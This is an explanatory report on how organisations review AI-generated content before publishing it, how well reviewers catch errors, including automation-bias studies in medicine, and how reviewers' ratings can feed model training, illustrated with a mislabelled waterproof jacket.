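# Human review of AI-generated content and the use of reviewers' ratings to improve models

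## What review and ratings are for

Human review of AI-generated content is the practice of having a person check text, images or other material from a generative AI model before an organisation publishes or sends it. A retailer might review product descriptions this way, and a newsroom might review summaries. Companies that develop models also record people's judgements of generated material and train later models on them. Review and training are separate safeguards, though they are easily confused because the same judgement can serve both. Review applies to an output that already exists, while training changes the model and therefore its future outputs.

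In this report, *review before release* means that a person checks generated content before it reaches its audience and has the power to change or stop it. A *reviewer* is a person who does this check for the organisation that will publish or send the content. *Rater* is a broader term for anyone whose judgement of an output is recorded for evaluation or training. A *rating* is the recorded judgement, such as a thumbs-up, a score or a choice between two outputs. A *training signal* is any information a developer uses to change a model's behaviour through further training.

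### How a model produces an output

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one of the likely tokens and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text until the output is complete. No step in this process checks the text against what it describes. The token probabilities depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are numbers, often many billions of them. The developer arrived at these numbers by running the model over an enormous amount of text and adjusting them until its predictions improved. Image generators follow other steps, but they also depend on weights set by training.

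Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models from people's judgements, compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without further training in how to respond to people, begins with George W. Bush and then runs on through scraps of web text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had such training, gives Bush's name and his dates in office and stops.

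Anyone who uses a model can change its output by changing the prompt, the text it starts from. A retailer that finds its product descriptions too long can add "use no more than sixty words" to the instructions sent with every request. This changes which tokens are likely to follow without changing the model's weights. The effect starts at once and lasts until someone deletes the line. In training, the developer uses examples of good output, or judgements about which outputs are good, to adjust the weights so that output of that kind becomes more likely. A model trained to produce short descriptions then tends to write them even without an instruction to do so. Further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of examples, is called fine-tuning.

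When a user tells a chatbot that its last answer was wrong, the correction becomes part of the prompt but doesn't change the model's weights. The next answer is often better, so the model can seem to have learnt something, but the next conversation starts from the same weights. Memory features typically work by placing saved notes in the new prompt.

### A jacket that is not waterproof

A retailer of outdoor clothing might use a model to write its product descriptions. The prompt for one light jacket includes the product record, which lists a nylon shell, a water-repellent coating, no waterproof rating, and untaped seams. The model returns a fluent paragraph that begins, "This waterproof jacket will keep you dry on autumn walks." This error probably occurs because "waterproof" is so common in descriptions of rain jackets, though nobody can tell the cause from the draft.

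It is common for people to review AI-generated text before publishing it. The tool in Amazon's *Product listings with gen AI* generates titles, bullet points and descriptions from a few words, an image or a web address. Amazon presents the results as drafts for sellers to edit and submit, and encourages them to review the generated details first. Shopify, whose software runs online shops, is firmer and tells merchants that they are responsible for reviewing all generated text before publishing it.

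The word matters to anyone who buys the jacket. *What's the difference between water-resistant and waterproof?*, from the clothing maker The North Face, describes a waterproof material as a complete barrier to water and a water-resistant jacket as able to withstand only so much rain. Bell's *How to choose a waterproof jacket that won't let you down*, written for the consumer organisation Which?, advises buyers to look for taped and sealed seams and a hydrostatic head (a measure of how much water a fabric can hold back before it leaks) of at least 5,000 mm. An editor with the product record open can see that this jacket has neither.

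The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), a British regulator, has ruled on a similar case. It upheld a complaint about the "Hurricane IsoGrip Waterproof Boot", which the retailer Mountain Warehouse advertised on its website in October 2016. The company had a test report showing that the boot let in no water over 15,000 cycles of simulated walking with roughly its bottom third in a water bath. But the testing company's own guideline for the word "waterproof" was 100,000 cycles, and the test's designers advised around 300,000 for a wet-weather boot. The ASA found the claim misleading. It also applied a rule that marketers must hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them, so a check after the first complaint comes too late. The ruling did not depend on who or what had written the description.

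In the jacket example, the editor changes "waterproof" to "water-resistant", tones down the promise about staying dry and releases the page. Keeping false claims from shoppers is the first purpose of her review, although reviewers do miss some errors. Her correction does not change the model, so with the same weights and prompt it may well write "waterproof" again for the next jacket.

The retailer then decides how to use the correction. It can add a rule to the prompt, for instance that "waterproof" requires a rating and taped seams in the product record. It can also store the draft with the corrected version and, once it has enough such pairs, train the model on them to make the unsupported word less likely. This training is meant to protect later releases, but it may not do so even if the first correction was right. For example, a model trained on many changes from "waterproof" to "water-resistant"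 might begin to undersell jackets that really are waterproof.

### Each use without the other

By default, at least two large developers do not train their models on the corrections a business makes to AI output. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, neither company trains on business customers' inputs or outputs unless the customer chooses to share them. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes how the owner of an organisation's account can switch sharing on.

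Even then, the editor's correction may not reach OpenAI. She made it in the retailer's catalogue, after the model had produced the text, so a log of inputs and outputs would contain the false draft but not the correction. The retailer would have to send the corrected text back deliberately, as feedback or as fine-tuning data. If it fine-tunes a version of the model for its own use, the corrections can change only that version, because sharing fine-tuning data with OpenAI is also off by default.

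When a business user clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it, after detaching it from the user's and customer's identifiers. The owner of a team or enterprise account can disable the buttons. In its services for individuals, OpenAI may also train on the whole conversation around a rating, even if the person has opted out of training generally. If the retailer's editor clicks thumbs-down on the jacket draft and then leaves for the afternoon, her judgement may end up in a training set, but the word "waterproof" is still in the draft and a colleague may publish it.

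Model developers also deliberately collect judgements of this kind about text that no one intends to release. Lambert describes interfaces that exist only to gather training data, including an early one from Anthropic in which a person converses with a model, sees two possible replies and picks one. No one else will read the worse reply, so the choice protects no readers and is useful only for the effect it may have on a later model.

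### Reviewer, annotator and end user

The reviewer usually sees one draft at a time. She can also consult sources that the model's developer lacks, such as the product record, the house rules and perhaps a colleague who has handled the jacket. She wants text that her employer can stand behind, in time for the page to go live. If the claim is false, her organisation receives the complaint. She approves, edits or rejects the draft, often without recording a reason.

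Paid annotators judge outputs for a developer or for a firm that supplies training data. They typically see a request and two or more outputs side by side, along with written instructions, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. They see the product record only if the task's designer included it. Annotators have reason to give judgements that conform to the instructions and that the client will accept. Lambert lists as an open question whether they in fact follow the instructions or their own values.

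End users are the people the output is for, such as a person who puts a question to a chatbot or a shopper who reads a jacket's description and clicks a button marked "helpful". They know their own purpose better than any reviewer or annotator does, but rating the output is incidental to that purpose. Sometimes the rating is a by-product of use. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures for one request, and Lambert reports that companies of this kind fine-tune their models on records of which picture a person selected. End users often cannot check a factual claim when they rate it. The shopper, for example, learns how the jacket performs in the rain only some weeks after rating its description.

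One person can hold two of these roles. The editor who clicks thumbs-down in the drafting tool is a reviewer to the retailer and an end user to the company that supplies the tool.

### Approval, rating and quality

Approval, a higher rating and a better output can each occur without the others. An approval is a reviewer's decision that an output may be released. A higher rating records that a rater scored one output above another or preferred it. A better output does its job better, and a product description's job includes describing the product accurately and helping the shopper choose.

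An editor who reads too quickly may approve poor text, such as a description that wrongly calls a boot "waterproof". Even a reviewer who asked for evidence might have approved that claim, because Mountain Warehouse had a test that the boot had passed. Good text can also be refused. An accurate, well-written description of the jacket may never be published because the supplier has postponed the launch, or because the text names a fabric brand that the retailer has no permission to mention. A developer would be wrong to treat that refusal as a judgment on the writing.

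Ratings don't reliably reflect quality when the rater lacks the relevant fact. Suppose an annotator compares two drafts for the jacket without seeing the product record, which lists it as water-resistant. One draft promises a waterproof shell for any downpour. The other offers a water-resistant layer for showers and suggests a different jacket for long days in the rain. The annotator could reasonably prefer the first because it is more confident and makes the jacket sound better, so the worse draft would get the higher rating. Quality can also improve without raising ratings. If a new version of the model corrects a jacket weight that the old version got wrong by forty grams, the description is better, but few shoppers know enough to rate it higher.

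A higher rating does not necessarily mean that the output is fit to approve, either. If both drafts contain the word "waterproof", an annotator can correctly prefer the clearer one even though the editor should release neither. Lambert says that the chosen answer in such data is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown, and that a model can still learn from a comparison in which every answer is wrong. A relative judgement can therefore be enough for training, but the editor has to decide whether a text can go out. Her approvals also contain no ranking. If she passes forty adequate descriptions, the record does not show which was the best.

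Some generated content has no product record behind it. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, put the results side by side, and asked which is better. Readers can't look up the answer, as they could if he had asked who the president is. Their preferences are a large part of what "better" can mean for a poem, so a rating comes much closer to measuring quality directly. For a product description, a single thumbs-up covers both whether the jacket is waterproof, which is a fact about its fabric and seams, and whether the sentence is pleasant to read, which is partly a matter of taste.

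## How organisations review generated content before release

The editor who corrected the jacket description read the whole draft with the product record open and could change any word. Organisations also use "review" for much lighter checks, including some in which nobody reads the text that goes out. Six forms of review are common, and an organisation may use several at once.

| Form | What the reviewer sees | What she may change | What she answers for |
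|---|---|---|---|
| Full editing | The whole item, ideally with its source material | Anything, and she can reject the item | The item as released, both facts and wording |
| Approval without editing | The whole item, often in a queue of similar ones | Nothing, but she can send the item back | The decision to release it |
| Specialist check (legal, medical, factual) | The item, or only the passages in her field | Claims in her field | Those claims |
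| Sampling | A share of the items | The sampled items, and sometimes whether the whole batch goes out | The sampled items and any estimate she bases on them |
| Automatic screening | Only the items that software flags as doubtful | The flagged items | Her decisions on those items |
| Template approval | The template or prompt, with a few example outputs | The template and the inputs it accepts | The template, but no single output |

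In each case the reviewer answers to her employer. A regulator usually deals with the organisation, as the Advertising Standards Authority did with Mountain Warehouse over its boot. When an organisation uses sampling or screening, a person reviews before release only the items they see in time to stop. When it approves a template, nobody reviews the individual outputs before release.

Rewriting a sentence usually sends an editor to the source, because she has to decide what it should say, whereas someone who only approves drafts can pass a fluent one without checking it. In *Three lessons IO's Editor-in-Chief learned from her AI colleague*, Vels (2026) describes nearly doing this at the Dutch news site IO+. She had asked the site's AI writing assistant for a story about five European startups working on AI and energy consumption. The overview looked good and she was almost ready to publish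 it, but she looked up all the companies first and found that two were American and one was Israeli. She would probably not have discovered this by rereading the draft, however carefully.

A specialist check leaves a different kind of gap. A lawyer who checks the wording of a jacket's warranty is not responsible for noticing that the listed weight is wrong. Even after three specialists have each approved their own part of a draft, it may contain paragraphs that none of them read closely, so someone also has to be responsible for the whole item.

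Sampling is better for estimating an error rate than for protecting any particular reader. Suppose ten of the retailer's 1,000 descriptions contain a false claim and an editor reads fifty that software picks at random. Each false description has a 95% chance of staying out of her sample, so the chance that she sees none of the ten is about 0.95 to the tenth power, or 60%. If she finds no errors in the fifty, the upper limit for the error rate at 95% confidence is about 6%, using the common shortcut of dividing three by the sample size. Both calculations assume that she recognises every error she reads, which is optimistic.

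Automatic screening can be very simple. The retailer's software could hold any draft that contains the word "waterproof" if the product record has no waterproof rating. Other screens give each item a score. Someone at the organisation chooses a threshold, and a person must review any item that scores above it, while the rest are released unread.

Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, has launched a screening tool called Made by Humans with the software company Flip-Pay. The tool warns editors inside the publishing system before they publish something that appears to be AI-generated, and it can also check for plagiarism. Neither check tests for accuracy, so the tool would not be expected to flag a false sentence that a reporter wrote herself.

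### A routing rule for the retailer

Few organisations can afford full editing for everything, so they need a way to decide which items get which check. Suppose the retailer generates 1,000 product descriptions a month. Its software tests each draft against four rules in order and applies the first one that fits:

1. If the draft makes a claim about health, safety or the environment, it goes to a specialist in that subject and then to an editor for full editing.
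2. If the draft contains a word from the retailer's evidence list, such as "waterproof" or "windproof", or a number that differs from the product record, it goes to an editor for full editing with the record open.
3. If the product belongs to a new range, or the retailer has changed the prompt or the model in the past two weeks, an editor approves the draft or sends it back.
4. Any other draft goes out unread, except for a random one in twenty, which an editor reads first.

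If the first three rules pick out 40, 160 and 200 drafts, 600 remain for the fourth, and an editor reads 30 of those. People then look at 430 drafts in the month and 570 go out unread. (These counts are invented, and a real retailer would have to measure its own.)

The jacket draft contains "waterproof", so it goes to an editor under the second rule. A draft that correctly calls another jacket waterproof also goes to her, because the list is meant to pick out claims that need evidence, whether or not they are true. The rules are ordered more by how much harm an error could do than by how likely it is. The model might describe climbing helmets correctly nearly every time, but a single error could lead to an injury.

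Two kinds of error still get past these rules. The first is a false claim that uses none of the listed words, such as "keep you bone dry in a downpour". A draft with that phrase would probably fall under the fourth rule and have a 95% chance of going unread. The retailer could use a second model to look for such claims in any wording, but that model will also make mistakes. An editor who finds the phrase in the random sample can add it to the list. The second is an error in the product record. If the supplier has wrongly entered taped seams and a waterproof rating, the false draft matches the record, and even an editor who compares the two will approve it.

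### Published policies and surveys of practice

The Plain Dealer, Cleveland's largest newspaper, publishes whole news articles that AI has drafted. According to The Spokesman-Review's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human*, one reporting fellowship there involved no writing, only filing notes to an AI writing tool. Each AI-drafted article ends with a note that Cleveland.com staff reviewed it. The reporter who gathered the facts could be an excellent reviewer, since she knows what she saw and heard. But readers can't tell from the note whether the reviewer was that reporter or an editor who had seen only the draft, or whether the reviewer checked the facts or just the prose.

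Software companies' policies tend to leave the review of generated content to their customers. Shopify's rule that merchants must review all generated text is as strict as any newspaper's, but merchants have to find the time to do it themselves.

In the 2025 edition of McKinsey's *The state of AI*, 27% of respondents whose organisations use generative AI said that employees review all of its content before use, for example before a customer sees a chatbot's response. IDM's *McKinsey Finds Workforce Fears Overblown as AI Implementation Grows* reports that a similar share said their organisations check no more than a fifth of it, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives that share as 30%. Full review was much more common in business, legal and other professional services than in other industries.

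A 2026 British survey produced the same 27% figure, though from a different group of people. The agency Reading Room surveyed 75 senior marketing leaders at UK organisations with revenue above £30 million, as half of a wider study of 150 digital transformation leaders. *UK marketers fail to check AI outputs, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 27% of the marketing leaders (about 20 people) always review AI-generated outputs before using them, and 12% (about 9 people) rarely or almost never do. Even if the 75 had been a random sample, the margin of error on the 27% would be about ten percentage points either way.

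Salivio gives the answers but not the wording of the question, so "always review" could mean that a marketer reads everything her team publishes, or that she glances at whatever a chatbot gives her. Reading Room's AI enablement lead used the figures to argue that marketers should check more, so the agency isn't neutral. The match with McKinsey's 27% is probably a coincidence, because McKinsey asked about whole organisations and all their generated content, including chatbot replies that marketers may never see.

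Managers may also not know how their staff use AI. The CHRO Association, a body for heads of human resources, summarises a survey in which 58% of American respondents had relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy, and half of employees had presented AI-generated content as their own. Much of this output was presumably never meant for publication, but an editor can't apply the rules for generated text to a draft if its writer hides where it came from. When Press Gazette surveyed more than 200 publishers, editors and journalists, 64% said their publication had no reliable way to check for unauthorised AI use. Press Gazette published that figure while launching a tool to detect such use.

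### What the word "reviewed" can cover

Times Intelligence Media Group, which runs fifteen local news sites in Britain, states in its terms and conditions that all material is "reviewed and approved by professional editors or journalists before publication". Press Gazette found six cases in which the sites had confused British places with places elsewhere that share their names. London News North ran a story about a school in Enfield, Connecticut, becoming apartments for seniors, as though it were in the north London borough of Enfield. The Manchester Mirror reported an investment in a veterinary laboratory in Bolton, Massachusetts, as though it were in the Bolton near Manchester. Standard Liverpool covered a permit for a mill in Utah, apparently because its owner is called Anfield Energy and Anfield is a part of Liverpool.

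James Cracknell, who edits rival local papers in north London, told Press Gazette that either nobody checks these stories or the people who do are clueless. It is unclear which is true, since a person may have clicked "approve" on every story. But several of the stories linked to the original report, where a reviewer would have seen the mistake within a minute. Press Gazette also found subheadings such as "Inverted Pyramid Structure", which look like remnants of a prompt. Even a reader without the sources would have questioned them. If anyone did review the stories, they can't have read them carefully. The group did not reply to Press Gazette's questions.

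At Quartz, a business news site, one reporter may be publishing more than one person can check. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under the name of Cris Tolomia on 8 October 2026, on subjects from dog breeds to cybersecurity and stock market moves. Waugh estimates the daily output at around 20,000 words, most of it rewritten from other sources. One person could read that in 80 minutes at 250 words a minute. In an eight-hour day, this would leave less than eight minutes per article to find the story, prompt the model and compare the result with the source. Tolomia could therefore have read every article before publication, but could hardly have verified each one. The writer and the reviewer would also be the same person, unless a colleague reads the articles too.

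Personalised content is even harder to review, because the finished text may not exist until someone receives it. An email with eight possible openings, twelve products, five offers and six closing lines has 2,880 versions. A reviewer can approve all thirty-one parts and still let through a combination that implies something false, such as an opening about long days in the rain above a jacket that is only water-resistant. If the parts are fixed, she can list the pairings that must not occur. When a model writes each email from scratch, there are no fixed parts to list, so she approves the prompt and a handful of examples instead.

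One response is to check content after release instead. NTU Singapore's *Why creative quality needs a rethink in the age of GenAI* (2026) makes this case for advertising. Brands used to show a few advertisements to consumers before a campaign, but they now produce hundreds or thousands of variations. The article therefore recommends that AI tools assess every variation once it is live and that brands link the results to measures such as ad recall and purchase intent. This may well improve later campaigns, but it isn't review before release, and it judges quality by whether an advertisement works. An email that calls the jacket waterproof might score very well, but the ASA's rule that advertisers hold their evidence before they publish would apply from the first recipient.

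### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, an organisation that publishes AI-generated or AI-manipulated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated or manipulated it. An exemption, quoted in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, applies if the content "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for its publication.

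Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, and organisations don't have to label content they generated before that date. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities handle most enforcement. The Commission has adopted guidelines for these authorities and for companies covered by the Act, which it published on 20 July 2026 as *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*.

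In those guidelines, the European Commission (2026) defines human review as a deliberate examination of the content's substance, including at least a fact-check, by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or similar body has the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses it in practice. Spell-checking, automated review, cursory approval and merely having an editorial policy do not count. If AI substantively changes the text after an editor has signed it off, the exemption lapses. Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and the public should be able to easily find out who holds it and how to contact them.

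Full editing meets this standard if the editor checks the facts. Approval without editing can also meet it, since the Commission asks only for the authority to change the text, but approval after a quick skim does not. With sampling and automatic screening, only the items a person examined seem to be exempt, because the content itself must have undergone review. Template approval seems the weakest basis for an exemption, because the model writes the text after the sign-off. The duty will often not arise for personalised text, because the Commission counts a text as published only if a fairly large and indeterminate number of people can access it. This excludes, for example, a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it.

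Under this test, the promise in Times Intelligence's terms would not count unless checks were actually carried out. Press Gazette's email to a contact address for one of the sites bounced, which would not help the group show that readers can reach whoever is responsible. Under the Act, a publisher with a day's output like Tolomia's would need to fact-check every article on a matter of public interest that it wanted to leave unlabelled.

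The standard also matters for newsrooms that automate checking. Kahn reports in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (2026) that publishers in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy already use AI systems to research, write and fact-check. One of the Commission's examples of insufficient review is an article that a second AI system reviews and edits before a human editor superficially checks its grammar.

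The European Media Freedom Act gives news organisations another reason to have a person review AI-generated content. According to Taylor Wessing's *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum*, the Act can give a media company extra protection when a very large online platform wants to restrict its content. To qualify, the company must declare, among other things, that it does not provide AI-generated content without human review or editorial control.

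Most of the retailer's product descriptions fall outside Article 50(4). The Commission gives product descriptions as an example of text that needs no disclosure, provided they make no claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. Descriptions with such claims may be covered, but under the retailer's first rule, most of these already go to a specialist and then to an editor. If both review them properly and the retailer takes editorial responsibility, these descriptions can also be published without a label.

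The exemption for human review covers only text, so it doesn't apply to pictures. The Commission counts an AI-generated product image as a deep fake if it could mislead people about the product's appearance, characteristics or use, for instance by making the product look better than it is. A retailer may place a photograph of a real jacket against a generated mountain without a label, as long as the picture doesn't mislead shoppers about the jacket. A generated picture that shows taped seams on a jacket that has none would need a label even if an editor had approved it, and the label would not make the picture lawful advertising.

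## How many errors reviewers catch

An editor can protect shoppers only from the errors she notices. The *detection rate* is the share of defective items that a reviewer identifies as defective. For example, an editor who stops 35 of 50 faulty descriptions has a detection rate of 70%. The *residual error rate* is the share of all items that an organisation releases with a defect after review. It depends on the model as well as the reviewer.

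Reviewers can also make *false rejections*, in which they send back a sound item or "correct" something that was right. If the editor does this to 2% of the 950 sound descriptions in a batch of 1,000, 19 good descriptions come out late or worse than they were. An editor who rejected everything would have a perfect detection rate, so judging a reviewer requires both the detection rate and the false rejection rate.

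If reviewers fix every defect they catch and add none of their own, then:

residual error rate = defect rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose the retailer's model gets 5% of 1,000 descriptions wrong and the editors catch 70% of the faulty ones. They catch 35 of the 50 and release 15. The retailer then switches to a better model that gets only 1% wrong. The editors now seldom find errors, so they read less carefully and catch only 40% of the ten faulty descriptions. They release six, but would have released only three if they had still caught 70%.

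Complacency doubled the number of published errors in this example, but shoppers still see fewer errors than they did with the old model. Even if the editors had stopped reading altogether, only ten errors would have reached the website. Publishing more could reverse this improvement. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on the limits of human oversight, Naito (2026) multiplies the same two terms by the volume of output. If the better model prompts the retailer to generate 5,000 descriptions a month, the six errors become thirty, twice as many as with the old model.

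Naito also points out that an organisation observes only the errors it catches. The retailer's log of corrections falls from 35 to 4, which looks like a ninefold improvement, but the errors shoppers see fall only from 15 to 6. The log would also contain four corrections if the model had made only four errors and the editors had caught them all.

The formula's detection rate covers every defective item, including those nobody reads. Under the retailer's routing rule, editors read 430 of 1,000 drafts. If those drafts contain 80% of the defects and the editors catch 70% of them, the overall detection rate is 56%. With 50 defects, 22 would go undetected.

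### Doctors checking AI-drafted messages

In a 2025 experiment, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply that the doctor could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

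The 20 doctors in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that only five noticed the ketoacidosis.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least one in five must have edited each faulty draft but left the error in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer checked the draft.

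In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use. The experiment was small, and no group of doctors wrote replies without a draft, so the results can't show how many of the errors the doctors would have made anyway. A doctor who doesn't know the current vaccination guidance would presumably get it wrong with or without a draft. Some doctors may also have been less careful because no real patient would read the replies.

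An older study, Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, reports that 7% of AI-generated replies to patients would have been unsafe to send unedited. If doctors caught a third of these, as in the study above, about 4.7% of all replies would still be unsafe. This is only a rough estimate because the two studies used different messages and errors.

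### Automation bias

One likely reason for such results is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A reviewer may agree with a false statement because a machine produced it, or stop looking for problems because the machine has flagged none.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for findings in breast images. The researchers showed a suggested category for each image and presented it as the output of an AI system, but they had decided themselves which suggestions would be wrong. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

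| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, gave the correct rating only 45.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was correct. They never rated the images without suggestions, so part of this gap may reflect help from correct suggestions rather than harm from wrong ones. Wrong suggestions were also common, at 30% of the second set.

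*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, once with AI and once without. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 cases as unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 when they read alone. Very experienced readers gave that rating to 19 of 30 cases both with and without AI. Experience seems to help, but it is hard to say how much with so few readers in either experiment.

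Generated text may encourage automation bias because it reads so well. In *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) warn that a fluent note with a serious error may get less scrutiny than a rough draft would. The false sentence about the waterproof jacket is also fluent, so "will keep you dry on autumn walks" would not make an editor slow down the way a clumsy phrase would.

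Dratsch suggests showing users how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but the experiment didn't test any of these measures. Naito cites research in which explanations of a system's output often failed to reduce automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors even though they had been trained in AI literacy. Telling editors to be careful is therefore unlikely to be enough.

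### Dictated notes and the 7.8% figure

Review can work much better than this. According to O'Kane and colleagues, human review reduced the share of speech recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 doctors had dictated at two American health care organisations. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared all three versions with their own careful transcription of the recording. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change the meaning of the note and so affect the patient's care.

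| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in all |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of errors by 91%, and the doctors' review then removed about half of the remaining errors. These figures are net of mistakes that reviewers added, such as when one transcriptionist typed "hom" for "him" while editing.

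The transcriptionists had several advantages over the doctors in Biro's experiment. They could listen to the recording, so finding an error was mostly a matter of comparing text with sound. Errors appeared in 96% of the unedited notes, so the transcriptionists had no reason to expect a clean draft. Many errors were also obvious nonsense of a kind that language models seldom produce, as when the software turned "follow up in 3 to 5 d" into "neck veins are evaluated".

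The doctors who signed the notes had less success. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left question marks and a blank for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that some doctors may not have read their notes thoroughly, if at all.

The errors that remained after the transcriptionists' review were also more serious on average. The share of errors that were clinically significant rose from 5.7% to 8.9%, although the number of such errors fell sharply. An error rate that counts every error equally can hide this, so a retailer should count false safety claims separately from misplaced commas.

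### Rare errors and missing information

Reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them, according to earlier research that Naito cites. An editor who reads 100 descriptions a day meets about five faulty ones at a 5% defect rate, but only one at 1%, and she may well miss it. Her effort then turns up little, and each quick approval that does no harm makes the next one easier.

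Biro and colleagues suggested that something similar had happened in their experiment, because most of the drafts were sound. But errors were not rare, since more than one draft in five was faulty. Every doctor also saw the same mix of drafts, and to measure the effect of rarity, the researchers would have needed to give some doctors fewer faulty drafts than others. The fall from 70% to 40% in the retailer's example is also an assumption, and the real fall could be smaller or larger.

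Having editors read fewer drafts closely might work better than asking them to stay alert through 1,000. Suppose the 200 riskiest drafts contain eight of the ten errors, and an editor who reads only those drafts catches 70% of the errors in them. The retailer would then release about four errors, compared with six when she skims all 1,000 drafts. This only works if the retailer can tell which drafts are risky.

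Omissions are harder to notice than false statements because there is no claim to check. If a description calls a jacket waterproof, the editor can check that against the product record. If it leaves out that the jacket runs a size small, every sentence may still be true, and to notice the gap she has to know already what the description should contain. In Biro's experiment, the reply about the possible blood clot omitted the warning the patient needed.

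O'Kane and colleagues report invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written clinical notes, and omissions affecting 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Of the invented sentences, 44% could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

A checklist can make omissions visible. The retailer's might list the fit, the care instructions and any safety warning that a description should include. An editor can also go down the product record and tick off each important fact when she finds it in the draft. O'Kane and colleagues recommend a checklist that covers omissions and a log of errors that reviewers missed. Both are sensible, but they give no figures for how many more errors a checklist would catch.

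### How far this applies to publishing

Biro's experiment is closer to an editor's work than the radiology studies are, because the doctors checked and corrected text. But they had to judge the drafts largely from their own medical knowledge, whereas an editor can often look up a claim. Doctors also have more reason to be careful than someone checking product descriptions. The doctors caught a third of the errors, but that isn't a reliable estimate for editors. Editors probably do share the general tendency to trust a fluent draft.

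Newsrooms often assume that their staff will catch errors in AI-generated content. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) describes four Norwegian newsrooms. All four had trained their staff extensively and required a person to approve AI-generated content before publication. The AI manager at the broadcaster TV2 was confident that good journalists and editors would see through such content. His counterpart at the newspaper Dagbladet said that source criticism should be second nature in the profession. Neither comment is evidence of how many errors their colleagues catch.

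*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) reports a small test in which professional journalists used AI to turn articles into short news videos. An editor found six major and eight minor errors in the results. Four of the major errors and five of the minor ones came from the AI, and the journalists had not caught them before filming. Many were problems of craft, such as empty dialogue or too few facts. In one script, a character talked about "training" his own railings, and the editor asked whether this was a local phrase. The journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." The counts include only the errors that remained, so they don't show what share of the AI's errors the journalists caught.

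*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports a check of 100 newspaper articles that software had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. At least one invented claim turned up in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. The 41% is the error rate after any review, so it doesn't show how well editors catch errors. The same rate would result if 41% of the drafts were faulty and nobody checked them, or if 82% were faulty and editors fixed half of those.

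Reviewers also miss errors in text written by people. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. Peer reviewers mainly judge whether a paper is worth accepting, so they may not have been reading for errors. Still, the result suggests that some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary inattention or a lack of time.

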